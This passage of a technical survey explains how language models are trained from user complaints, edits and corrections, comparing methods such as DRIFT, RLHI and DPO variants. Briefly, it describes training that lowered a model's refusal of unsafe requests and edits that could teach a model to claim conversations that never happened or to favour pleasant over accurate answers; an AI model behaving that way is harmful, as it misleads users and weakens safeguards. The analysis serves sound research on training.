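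They also tested a variant that needs no complaint. The model writes 64 responses to a request, a reward model given the persona scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become the pair. The baseline for this variant uses the same reward model without the persona.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Win rate on held-out users' requests | AlpacaEval2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
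|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

For the held-out users column, OpenAI's model o3 compared each response with ChatGPT's original reply, using the user's persona. Rewriting with the user's message scored 5.7 points higher than rewriting without it on this test, but only 0.5 and 1.2 points higher on the general benchmarks. The message evidently contains much more information about what this user wants than about how to answer other people.

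Ten human judges each compared 50 responses and preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained Llama 72.6% of the time. They did not compare it with the model trained on rewrites from scratch, so this result doesn't show whether using the users' messages improved the responses.

Filtering mattered more than any other choice that Jin and colleagues tested. They dropped rewrites that scored below the original. They also removed pairs whose rejected reply was short or very poor, and pairs with a large gap in reward, because they take all three as signs of a bad prompt. They report that guided rewrites improved the model by 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the standard ones with these filters, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without them.

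Some of the users' complaints may not apply to the replies marked as rejected, though. The users were reacting to ChatGPT's replies. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama write the assistant's side of each conversation, so the users never saw the rejected replies.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, they took 10,000 wrong solutions and simulated a user who pointed out the first faulty step without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated user always found the right step, which makes it a much better critic than most operators.

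### DRIFT

DRIFT stands for Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training. Wang and colleagues designed it for logs that contain many complaints and little praise. It works as follows:

1. Train the starting model with DPO on the 491 seed pairs, in which a user complained about one reply and was satisfied with a revised one.
2. For every rejected reply in the log, show the current model the conversation, including the complaint, and ask it to improve. Sample one new reply.
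3. Pair the new reply, as chosen, with the logged reply, as rejected. Train with DPO for one pass through these pairs.
4. Go back to step 2 with the updated model.

The rejected replies stay the same from round to round, while the chosen ones come from a model that should be getting better.

Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with two other methods, starting each from the same 491 pairs. SPIN, a self-play method, does the opposite of DRIFT, using a logged reply that satisfied the user as the chosen reply and a fresh sample from the model as the rejected one. In iterative DPO, the model writes both replies but is shown the user's complaint only when writing the chosen one.

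The experiments trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. SPIN had only about 4,000 examples because satisfied users are scarce. DRIFT and iterative DPO each ran once with 4,000 examples, for a fair comparison, and once with all roughly 11,000 cases of user dissatisfaction.

WildBench has 1,024 difficult requests from real users, and a language model scores the answers. In AlpacaEval2, a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The table gives WildBench scores and AlpacaEval2 win rates, with length-adjusted win rates in brackets.

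| Method and number of examples | Round | 7B WildBench | 7B AlpacaEval2 | 14B WildBench | 14B AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 48.7 | 37.7 (39.7) | 55.1 | 36.7 (43.6) |
| Seed pairs only, 491 | – | 49.1 | 42.7 (42.1) | 54.9 | 40.3 (45.8) |
| SPIN, 4,000 | 1 | 42.9 | 26.2 (34.1) | 47.2 | 25.5 (37.3) |
| | 2 | 37.9 | 20.6 (29.0) | 44.0 | 18.6 (30.9) |
| Iterative DPO, 4,000 | 1 | 47.1 | 41.6 (41.4) | 51.8 | 37.1 (43.1) |
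| | 2 | 48.9 | 41.2 (40.1) | 56.6 | 48.3 (47.3) |
| DRIFT, 4,000 | 1 | 51.1 | 42.7 (41.4) | 58.4 | 48.8 (45.4) |
| | 2 | 51.1 | 43.8 (41.5) | 57.6 | 46.8 (43.5) |
| Iterative DPO, 11,000 | 1 | 46.3 | 40.4 (39.9) | 52.3 | 38.1 (44.0) |
| | 2 | 46.2 | 35.8 (37.1) | 51.4 | 32.9 (37.9) |
| DRIFT, 11,000 | 1 | 50.6 | 43.9 (40.3) | 57.3 | 48.6 (47.5) |
| | 2 | 51.7 | 46.6 (42.7) | 58.3 | 45.3 (44.9) |

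With all the data, DRIFT raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score by 3.0 points (a relative gain that Wang and colleagues give as 6.23%) and its AlpacaEval2 win rate by 8.95 percentage points. DRIFT scored higher than both rival methods on WildBench at either model size. On AlpacaEval2, iterative DPO with 4,000 examples overtook it in the second round with the 14-billion-parameter model. In a longer run with the smaller model, DRIFT's WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and was 51.2 in the fifth, while the other two methods' scores fell after the first round.

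The length-adjusted figures are less impressive. Training on the 491 seed pairs alone raised the smaller model's score from 39.7% to 42.1%, and two rounds of DRIFT on 11,000 cases added another 0.6 points. After DRIFT, the larger model scored slightly below its seed-only version. On WildBench, the seed pairs made almost no difference and DRIFT clearly improved the scores, but the DRIFT models' answers were also longer than the untrained models', by 10% at 7 billion parameters and 22% at 14 billion. Models that act as judges tend to favour long answers, so length may explain some of the improvement.

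DRIFT also improved a different model less. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 60.8 on WildBench before DRIFT, 61.7 after one round and 60.9 after two.

### Do real rejections keep the halves apart?

Wang and colleagues attribute their results to how much the two replies in a pair differ. Let s be the score that DPO gives the chosen reply minus the score it gives the rejected one. Each pair changes the model in proportion to sigmoid(−s) times the difference between two directions, one that makes the chosen reply more probable and one that makes the rejected reply more probable. If a model writes both replies, they can become so alike that the two directions nearly cancel. The same happens in SPIN once the model has learned to reproduce the logged replies, because its samples then look just like the chosen replies. Wang and colleagues argue that DRIFT avoids this because its rejected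 reply is always a real failure from the log, which the chosen reply, a fresh sample, is unlikely to resemble.

The DRIFT paper supports the argument with a proof that DRIFT's training signal doesn't vanish, but the proof establishes less than that. It bounds the average strength of the changes that individual pairs make for DRIFT, but the strength of the average change for SPIN. Pairs can push in opposite directions and cancel out, so the average change can be zero even when the individual changes are strong. SPIN could also satisfy the condition for DRIFT's bound. A further theorem says that DRIFT improves the model's true quality, but it assumes that the chosen reply is better in a fixed share of pairs and that the training direction tends to agree with real quality. A developer with the refund log can't take either assumption for granted.

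Two experiments in the DRIFT paper suggest that the users' complaints were not essential. Removing the complaint and the request to improve from the sampling prompt lowered the smaller model's WildBench score after two rounds only from 51.7 to 51.0. When trained with DRIFT on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the answers and no user had rejected anything, the larger model reached 59.3, higher than with the real complaints.

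A simpler explanation is that the chosen replies came from a better model. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies in WildChat. A later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 30.0 in the WildBench results that Wang and colleagues list, far below the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen at 48.7. A fresh sample from Qwen would often be better than a GPT-3.5 reply, whether or not anyone had complained. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. It found that across 21 preference datasets, the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses strongly predicted how much a model gained from training, though beyond a certain point a larger gap didn't help.

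The same explanation works for SPIN's decline, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a fixed set of replies becoming outdated. SPIN's chosen replies came from the older models, and imitating worse answers would be enough to explain a drop in the first round. The second round trained the model on more such replies. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only to imitate the replies in WildFeedback, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval2 fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.

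This matters a great deal for a company that trains on its own logs, because its rejected replies are on-policy or nearly so. A fresh sample therefore has no initial advantage over them. WildFeedback, RLHI and DRIFT did not test this case, since each used conversations with a different model from the one it trained.

### A study in which feedback helped less

Liu and colleagues, whose study appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025, tried to find out whether the content of a complaint improves training, or whether a developer might as well ignore it. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to users' requests under three conditions:

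- The requests were a random sample, and GPT-4o-mini saw only the request.
- The requests were ones whose answers had drawn complaints, and GPT-4o-mini again saw only the request.
- The requests were ones whose answers had drawn complaints, and GPT-4o-mini also saw the old answer and the complaint.

For each condition, the researchers drew 20,000 conversations from WildChat and, separately, 20,000 from the chatbot comparison site. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers, and repeated each run five times. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench.

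| Model and source of requests | Benchmark | Random requests | Requests with complaints | Complaint shown as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, comparison site | MT-Bench | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| | WildBench | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | MT-Bench | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| | WildBench | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, comparison site | MT-Bench | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| | WildBench | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
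| Mistral, WildChat | MT-Bench | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| | WildBench | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests improved both models on both benchmarks, as expected with a stronger teacher. Showing the teacher the complaint helped on MT-Bench in three of the four comparisons with random requests. On WildBench it lowered the score every time, by almost half for Mistral trained on WildChat. Using requests that had drawn complaints without showing the teacher the complaints made no consistent difference on MT-Bench and never helped on WildBench.

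The reason is that the complaint moved the answers away from what the user first asked for. When a reward model scored answers against the original request alone, those written with the complaint beat those written without it only 19% of the time on the comparison-site data and 9% on WildChat. Even when the scoring also took the complaint into account, they won slightly less than half the time.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are long and precise, and that a model trained to supply what users left unsaid may follow precise instructions less closely. They also raise the possibility that complaints help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

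### How the results fit together

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Where researchers compared answers written with the complaint against answers written without it, the complaint added little or nothing on general benchmarks, including about a point in RLHI and similarly little in DRIFT without its guiding prompt. Liu and colleagues found a loss on WildBench but gains on MT-Bench. The clearest benefit comes from RLHI's test on held-out users, where the judge knew what each user liked. General benchmarks don't measure whether a model has learned what a particular user wanted.

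The training methods also differed. In these runs, Liu and colleagues trained their models to imitate the new answers without showing them the rejected ones. WildFeedback, RLHI and DRIFT all used DPO, which also makes the rejected reply less probable. Jin and colleagues found that imitating their chosen answers alone worked less well than DPO. If a new answer is only partly better, a model that imitates it also learns its faults, while training on the pair puts more weight on the differences between the two answers.

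Noise probably accounts for some of the rest. Liu and colleagues used every complaint their classifier found, though the classifier was often wrong. Jin and colleagues got most of their improvement only after filtering. But their filter was a reward model trained on conventional preference data, so some of what the final model learned may have come from that data's annotators.

None of these experiments separated complaints about facts from complaints about taste. A 30-day refund policy applies to every customer, so a model that learns it will draft better replies for all of them, but a shorter letter may suit one operator and not another. Training on both kinds of complaint together could easily reduce a model's factual errors while making it worse at following instructions, and an average benchmark score would hide the difference.

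## Making preference pairs from corrections

An operator who receives the draft "You will have your refund within 14 days" can change 14 to 30 and send it. The log then contains a preference pair, with the edited text as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one. Because the correction comes from the person answering the customer, the developer doesn't need a second model to guess what that person wanted.

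The edited text may still be far from ideal. An operator with forty messages waiting might fix a wrong number and leave a clumsy sentence next to it. A developer who treats the edit as a preference pair assumes only that the edited text is better than the original draft.

### Learning from small improvements

Coactive learning is a theory of how a system can learn from people who improve its output without perfecting it. Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced it in 2012, and *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended it to language models.

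Write R(y) for how much the user values a response y, a number that the system never sees. Let y be the draft, y' the edited text and y* the best possible response. The theory requires that

R(y') − R(y) ≥ α × (R(y*) − R(y)) − ξ

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user makes. If the draft is worth 4, the edited text 7 and the best response 10, α is 0.5. The term ξ allows for edits that fall short of this share or make the text worse.

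The guarantee concerns the average shortfall, R(y*) − R(y), over many rounds. Rearranging the inequality gives

R(y*) − R(y) ≤ (R(y') − R(y) + ξ) / α

The system always sends the response that it scores highest, so it must have scored its draft at least as high as the edited text. Every real improvement therefore reveals a pair that the system ranked the wrong way round, and R(y') − R(y) is the value it lost by doing so. Averaging over all rounds gives

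average shortfall ≤ (average ranking loss + average ξ) / α

As the system learns to rank edits above drafts, its drafts approach the best response. Weak edits loosen the bound (by a factor of ten if α is 0.1) but don't prevent learning. Bad edits are more serious because the bound never reaches zero if the average ξ stays above zero.

For a simple linear scoring function, the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, however many responses are possible. Tucker and colleagues don't expect a similar formula for large neural networks. A language model can't search every possible text for the one it scores highest, so their algorithm, CoRLL, samples one or more responses and sends the one with the highest DPO reward. It updates the model with DPO once it has collected a batch of edits.

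CoRLL was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a 13-billion-parameter assistant. Hiring people to edit would have cost too much, so a second, better-trained model simulated the user. In one setting, this expert model generated five alternatives and returned the one that improved on the draft by the smallest amount. GPT-4 then judged the trained summariser's output better than the untrained one's 67% of the time, compared with 56% when the summariser learned from correctly ranked pairs of its own samples instead. For the assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%.

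As with DRIFT, part of that advantage probably comes from a better model having written the chosen text.

The method also worked when many labels were wrong. In a noisier version, the expert returned its best attempt even when it couldn't improve on the draft. By late in training, over 35% of the summary pairs and over 45% of the assistant pairs favored the worse response, yet the win rates barely changed. These mistakes were mild, however, because the expert always returned the best of its failed attempts. An operator who confidently types the wrong refund date makes a larger error, and colleagues may repeat it.

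### Three uses of one edit

Misra and colleagues point out that a single edit can train a model in three ways.

The simplest is to imitate the edited text. The loss is

−log p(y')

where p(y') is the policy's probability for the edited text. This treats the edit as a model answer, including any faults that the operator left in.

The second use is to apply the DPO loss to a preference pair, with the edited text y' as the chosen response and the draft y as the rejected one.

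The third is to use the edit cost, a measure of how much the person changed. Misra and colleagues count the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the edited text, and divide it by the length of the draft. The refund draft has eight words and the operator replaced one, so the edit cost is 1/8, or 0.125. The developer trains a model f to predict the cost c of each draft, with the loss

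(f(y) − c)²

and then looks for the policy that minimises

average f(y) + β × KL(policy, reference)

Reversing the sign of f gives a reward model. Unlike a model trained on comparisons, it has a natural zero, because a value of 0 means that nobody changed the draft. However, the draft may be unchanged because nobody read it.

Edit cost measures how much text people change, which is a poor guide to how much the change matters. The edit cost is 0.125 for correcting the date and 1 for adding an eight-word apology. A policy trained to lower edit cost is therefore rewarded eight times as much for including the apology as for getting the date right.

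Misra and colleagues also work out when each method should do best. Imitation works well if users often turn a draft into the ideal response in one edit. If the probability of this is at least 0.3 for every draft, a perfect imitator of their edits ends up at most 70% as far from the ideal policy as the original model was. More edits of the same kind can't guarantee a smaller distance. The pair method has no such limit, but it needs data that cover the responses the trained policy might give. Learning from cost suits cases where a simple function predicts the cost.

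### From edits to the Bradley-Terry model

The DPO loss relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which describes people comparing two responses. With an edit, the language model writes one response and the user revises it into the other, so nobody compares two finished responses. Misra and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry formula can still hold under an assumption about how people edit.

Write q(y→y') for the probability that a user who receives y turns it into y', and c(y) for the average edit cost of y. The ideal policy p* has the form given earlier for the best policy, with −c(y) as the reward:

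p*(y) = ref(y) × exp(−c(y) / β) / Z

The assumption, which they call the balance equation, is

q(y→y') / q(y'→y) = p*(y') / p*(y)

If y' is three times as probable as y under the ideal policy, users are three times as likely to change y into y' as to change y' into y. The derivation then takes four steps.

1. The same two texts can enter the log in two ways. Either the model writes y and the user turns it into y', which has probability ref(y) × q(y→y'), or the model writes y' and the user turns it into y, which has probability ref(y') × q(y'→y).

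2. Given that the log contains these two texts, the probability that y' is the edited one, and so the preferred one, is

 P = ref(y) q(y→y') / [ref(y) q(y→y') + ref(y') q(y'→y)]

3. Dividing the top and bottom by ref(y) q(y→y') and applying the balance equation gives

 P = 1 / (1 + ref(y') p*(y) / [ref(y) p*(y')])

4. Putting in the formula for p* cancels ref(y), ref(y') and Z, and leaves

 P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c(y) − c(y')) / β)) = sigmoid((c(y) − c(y')) / β)

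This is the Bradley-Terry model with −c/β as the score. The last line of the published derivation omits the division by β, which is correct only when β is 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and users change, on average, 20% of the draft and 10% of the corrected text. The formula then gives a probability of 0.73 that the corrected text is preferred. Without the division, the probability would be 0.52.

The omission also affects the DPO loss, which multiplies its logarithms by a separate β. If edits follow the formula above, DPO recovers p* only when that multiplier is 1. With 0.1 in both places, DPO would favour easily accepted text ten times as strongly as p* does, on a logarithmic scale. This probably made little difference to the experiments by Misra and colleagues, because they chose the multiplier by testing several values on held-out edits.

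Real users would break the balance equation, which requires every edit to happen in reverse at least occasionally. In the example, if the reference policy assigns both texts the same probability, operators would have to change the correct date to the wrong one 37% as often as they fix the wrong one. Operators who know the shop's policy never do that. A smaller β would bring that percentage closer to zero, but the same β must also describe changes of tone, which people make in both directions.

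Operators also use information that the model doesn't have. One who has spoken to the warehouse might add "I have spoken to the warehouse" to a letter. The edit improves the letter, but a model trained on it may learn to claim conversations that never took place. Finally, operators may not share an ideal policy. If one shortens every letter and another lengthens them, their combined edits may not fit any single p*.

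### Results with simulated and real editors

Misra and colleagues tested these methods on summaries and emails written by Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited each draft to suit hidden preferences, such as "second person narrative" or "brief". These preferences depended on the kind of source article. A strong editor applied every relevant preference, while a weak editor applied only a random selection.

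The training data contained 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails from each type of editor. Every trained model then wrote 200 texts for a strong editor. The researchers did not run the method that learns from edit cost, because it was too hard to implement, but they added two combinations. One adds the imitation loss to the DPO loss:

DPO loss + λ × imitation loss

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The other keeps several trained models and, during use, increasingly relies on the one whose drafts have needed the least editing. The table shows the mean edit cost, so lower is better.

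| Training method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and imitation combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation did much better on summaries when it learned from the strong editor, as the theory predicts. When DPO learned from the strong editor, it made the summaries worse than no training, with 1.08 changes per word of the draft against 0.95. Adding the imitation loss brought this down to 0.21, the best result in the table. On emails, the combination did no better than DPO alone when it learned from the strong editor, and was no real improvement on the untrained model when it learned from the weak one. Misra and colleagues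 suspect that they chose λ poorly. The main patterns held when a different language model did the editing at test time.

The models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off such repetition for all methods before measuring the cost. DPO's poor summaries may therefore reflect a flaw in how it handles this kind of pair rather than bad edits, since models trained by imitation learned well from the same data.

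The best evidence from real users comes from imitation. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model for programmers at Tencent Cloud. When the model makes a suggestion, their system records the code before and after the cursor. When the programmer moves elsewhere, the system takes the code now between those two sections, whether the programmer accepted the suggestion, changed it or typed something else. A language model shortens this code to the part that would have made a sensible suggestion and filters out unsafe or faulty examples. The completion model learns to produce the shortened code directly.

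Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 37.6% for the Echo model and 25.0% for a model trained on conventional data. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, so the gain didn't come only from making fewer suggestions. Some training examples teach the model to suggest nothing, and including too many of them made it reluctant to suggest anything. Dong and colleagues also warn that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround, which a model trained to imitate it would learn as the right solution.

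### When the two texts are almost identical

The refund draft and its correction differ by one number. The pair therefore isolates the fault, but DPO can handle it badly.

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The DPO loss subtracts one text's log-probabilities from the other's, so the first six words, "You will have your refund within", cancel because they are the same in both texts and follow the same prompt. The loss depends only on the number and the words after it. Those later words are also the same in both texts, but their probabilities can differ because they follow different numbers.

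DPO makes 30 more probable and 14 less probable, as intended. But it can also lower its loss by making "days" less probable after "within 14". The model represents "within 14" and "within 30" very similarly, so "days" tends to become less probable after "within 30" as well. In a long letter, small drops in the probability of all the later words can outweigh the gain on the number, making the corrected letter as a whole less probable.

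*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simplified model in which the chosen and rejected texts differ by one word in the middle. The proof assumes that the later words are at least as probable after the right word as after the wrong one. After one training step, the probability of the shared opening stays the same, the probability of the corrected word rises, and the probability of the later words in the chosen text falls. The fall is larger when more text follows the correction.

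Their more general result doesn't depend on where the difference falls. Let g be the direction in which a training step would have to move the model's parameters to raise the chosen text's probability fastest, and h the same for the rejected text. For a small step, the changes in log-probability are proportional to

chosen: |g|² − g·h

rejected: g·h − |h|²

where g·h is large when the two directions are similar. If |g|² is 4, |h|² is 9 and g·h is 5, the chosen text changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4. The gap between them grows by 3, so the loss falls, although both texts have become less probable.

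When DPO training makes both the corrected letter and the draft less likely, the lost probability has to go to other texts. Suppose both letters start with a probability of 0.02, and training lowers the corrected letter to 0.01 and the draft to 0.001. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But the two letters together have lost 0.029, and the loss function has no term for the responses that gain it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed experimentally that probability can move to responses outside the training data.

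Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction with GPT-2, which they trained to label the mood of short messages. When the answers were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", DPO raised the probability of the correct one. When both answers continued with the same words, DPO lowered the probability of the correct answer, and the drop was larger with a longer continuation. In a more realistic test on human comparisons of summaries, DPO also tended to lower the probability of both summaries.

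Whether this does harm depends on which responses become more likely. The refund model might shift towards "Your refund will arrive within 30 days", which would be fine. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found worse cases in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average in runs like this, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. Most pairs contained two refusals, and the model's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

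Their results complicate the explanation based on shared wording. In UltraFeedback, a measure based on the model's internal representations of the two responses predicted whether the chosen one would lose probability, but the number of edits separating them did not. However, UltraFeedback mostly pairs answers that different models wrote independently, so it contains few pairs like the refund letters, and the test provides little evidence about them. The most damaging pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. If the same is true of edits, an operator who deletes a paragraph creates a riskier pair than one who adds a sentence.

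### Remedies for falling probabilities

The simplest remedy is the imitation loss that Misra and colleagues added, which directly rewards the model for making the edited text probable. Yuan and colleagues found that four methods with such a term all raised the probability of the chosen text. *DPO-Shift* (2025) instead multiplies the rejected text's reward by a number between 0 and 1, so that training lowers that text's probability less strongly.

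Razin and colleagues found that adding an imitation loss prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct responses raised refusals further. When they kept more than about 15% of the pairs, refusals fell again. A company with a few thousand edits can hardly spare 85% of them, and the filter might remove the small corrections that identify a fault most clearly.

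Researchers disagree about whether pairs should be similar. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), nearly identical responses give DPO little to learn from, and the quality of the chosen response matters most. *DCRM* (2025) favours pairs with few differences, most of which the developer wants, as in the refund edit.

An experiment by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, suggests that both may be right, depending on the loss. GPT-4 Turbo revised 32,000 of Llama 3's answers, changing as little as it could while improving them. The researchers trained Llama 3 on these pairs with DPO and with a loss of their own:

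−sigmoid(r(y')) + sigmoid(r(y))

where r(y) is β log(p(y) / ref(y)). This loss judges each text separately, so it falls when the revised text gains probability and when the draft loses it. On MixEval-Hard, a test with known correct answers, DPO's best version gained 0.55 points and the new loss gained 7.65. On a later set of questions, the gains were much closer, at 5.05 and 5.95. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote its answers from scratch instead of revising, even DPO's best version lost 5 points on the first set. Small revisions were therefore better material than complete rewrites by the same model, but on one of the two sets DPO made poor use of them. "Small" is relative here, since the average revision changed about 1,100 characters.

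A developer can also avoid the problem by training a separate reward model. Its scores aren't probabilities and don't have to add up to one, so it does no harm if both letters' scores fall together. A pair that differs only in the disputed number is a good training example for a reward model, because neither the apology nor the length of the letter can explain the preference.

### Corrections made in words

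Many people tell the model what was wrong instead of editing its output. A message such as "The refund takes 30 days, not 14" contains the same information as the edit, but the developer has no corrected letter. In RLHI, the model writes one. Kleine Buening and colleagues skip that step by using the method already described, which scores each word of the original reply by how its probability changes when the model is given the complaint.

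The complaint goes into the prompt as a "future user message", with an instruction to use it as guidance. Suppose "14" had a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.05 after it. Its score is log(0.05 / 0.6), or about −2.5. If "days" goes from 0.99 to 0.98, its score is about −0.01. Training therefore strongly lowers the probability of "14" and leaves the rest of the letter almost unchanged. DPO doesn't guarantee this for near-identical pairs.

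In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. The method can penalise the unwanted explanation without penalising the answer.

This is called self-distillation because the model that has read the complaint acts as the teacher for the same model before reading it. The full method compares the two versions' probabilities for every possible next word, which would raise the probability of 30 directly. The experiments used an approximation that needs less compute and scores only the word the model wrote. Lowering the probability of 14 then raises every alternative by the same factor, so 30 gains no advantage over 10.

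Qwen3-8B improved on AlpacaEval2 without losses on the main tests of instruction-following, mathematics, coding and knowledge. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval2, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard technical prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. Two versions of another model, Olmo 3, improved only slightly. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the model can already make good use of a complaint. That seems right, because the model is its own teacher, and if it can't infer what "the date is wrong" implies, adding that message won't improve its probabilities.

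The method also tolerates messages that aren't complaints. In examples the researchers examined, an unrelated follow-up such as "What is 27*4?" produced scores close to zero. Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, not filtered for feedback, raised its AlpacaEval2 score from 49.3% to 50.7%, but its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. Tolerating unrelated messages is useful because classifiers miss many complaints, and a method that can use every message relies less on classifiers.

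*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar technique that Cursor used to train its commercial coding agent. Cursor inserted short hints at the points where the agent went wrong. For example, if the agent called a tool that didn't exist, the hint listed the available tools. Training then moved the model's probabilities for that step without the hint towards those it had with the hint. Cursor constructed the hints itself rather than taking them from users, and it doesn't report how much they contributed to the agent's performance.

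### Applying one person's correction too widely

People rarely say where a correction applies. The 30-day refund rule may hold for the whole shop or only for shoes, and "Keep it shorter" may be one operator's taste. A preference pair doesn't record this scope, so a reward model trained on the refund edit could learn that 30 days is right for refunds, that it is also right for deliveries, or that longer waits are better. Including the shop's policy in the prompt helps, because the model can then learn to reward answers that follow the policy instead of memorising a number.

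*RLVF* (2024) studied this problem with short written instructions about how a model should change. Existing training methods taught the model to follow an instruction but also changed its behaviour on unrelated prompts. The paper's method used language models to generate some training examples where the instruction applies and others where the model should behave as before. Training on both substantially reduced the unwanted changes, and the model still followed the instruction where it applied. For the refund correction, the second kind of example might include letters about delivery times. The operator's edit doesn't specify which prompts are unrelated, so somebody has to decide this separately.

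Even the best method in Misra and colleagues' experiment on summaries made this mistake. Their simulated user wanted a question-and-answer format for some kinds of article and other styles for the rest. In one failed example, the model used questions and answers when the user wanted foreshadowing and emojis. In another, it wrote plain prose when the user wanted questions and answers.

Training a separate model for each person avoids the conflict between users. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on messages from a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. If two users with these opposite tastes had shared the model, each user's messages would have undone the training from the other's.

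*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each correction as a rule instead of changing the model's weights. A language model decides whether the user meant the correction to last, which projects or tasks it covers and what exceptions it has. The system revises a rule if a later message contradicts it. Where possible, it also builds an automatic check that can block a forbidden action or send a reply back for revision before the user sees it.

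The checks matter because models often ignore rules in their prompts. Zhou and colleagues took 29 preferences from one programmer's past sessions and tested six models on new tasks. The models complied 31.6% of the time with no rules in the prompt, 55.0% with all the rules, and 54.0% with only the relevant ones. Adding explicit conditions and checks raised compliance to 70.1%.

In a larger test with simulated users, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with TellOnce broke at least one preference in 39.2% of its responses on one benchmark, compared with 81.5% for the best rival memory system. Its task scores hardly changed. A shop could use TellOnce to store the 30-day figure, limit it to refunds, and replace it on the day the policy changes. A reward model that had learned the old figure would keep penalising the new one until the developer retrained the model.

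## When the rejected answer was right

Suppose the shop's chatbot correctly tells a customer that a refund takes 30 days. The customer, who wanted the money this week, clicks thumbs-down. The log now contains a correct response marked as rejected, and a developer who treats it like any other rejection will train the model away from the right answer. The click shows only that the customer was displeased, which can happen for reasons other than a bad answer.

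| Cause | Example at the shop | What the reward model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Justified refusal | A customer asks for someone else's address, and the model declines | To score refusals low, including necessary ones |
| Unwelcome truth | The refund really does take 30 days | To score pleasant answers above accurate ones |
| Changed mind | An operator asks for a formal letter, then decides on a friendly one | To score formal letters low even when someone has asked for one |
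| Fault elsewhere in the product | The answer is right, but the returns page it links to is down | To score answers lower if they link to the returns page |
| Malice | Someone votes down correct answers on purpose | Whatever that person wants |

The damage depends on whether the wrong labels are spread evenly. Suppose people who judged only quality would choose the better of two answers with probability p, and that a share e of the labels then get reversed. The reward model sees the better answer chosen with probability

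p' = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, p' is 0.74. The gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2, to log(p' / (1 − p')), which is 1.0. The gap is still positive, so the reward model ranks the answers correctly, and with enough data it would do so for any e below one half. An outage that annoys customers regardless of what the chatbot wrote has roughly this effect.

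Anger at refusals is different because it affects only refusals. If e is 0.7 in the pairs where refusing was right, p' is 0.34 for those pairs, and the reward model ranks the refusal below the harmful answer. More data of the same kind would only make this ranking more certain.

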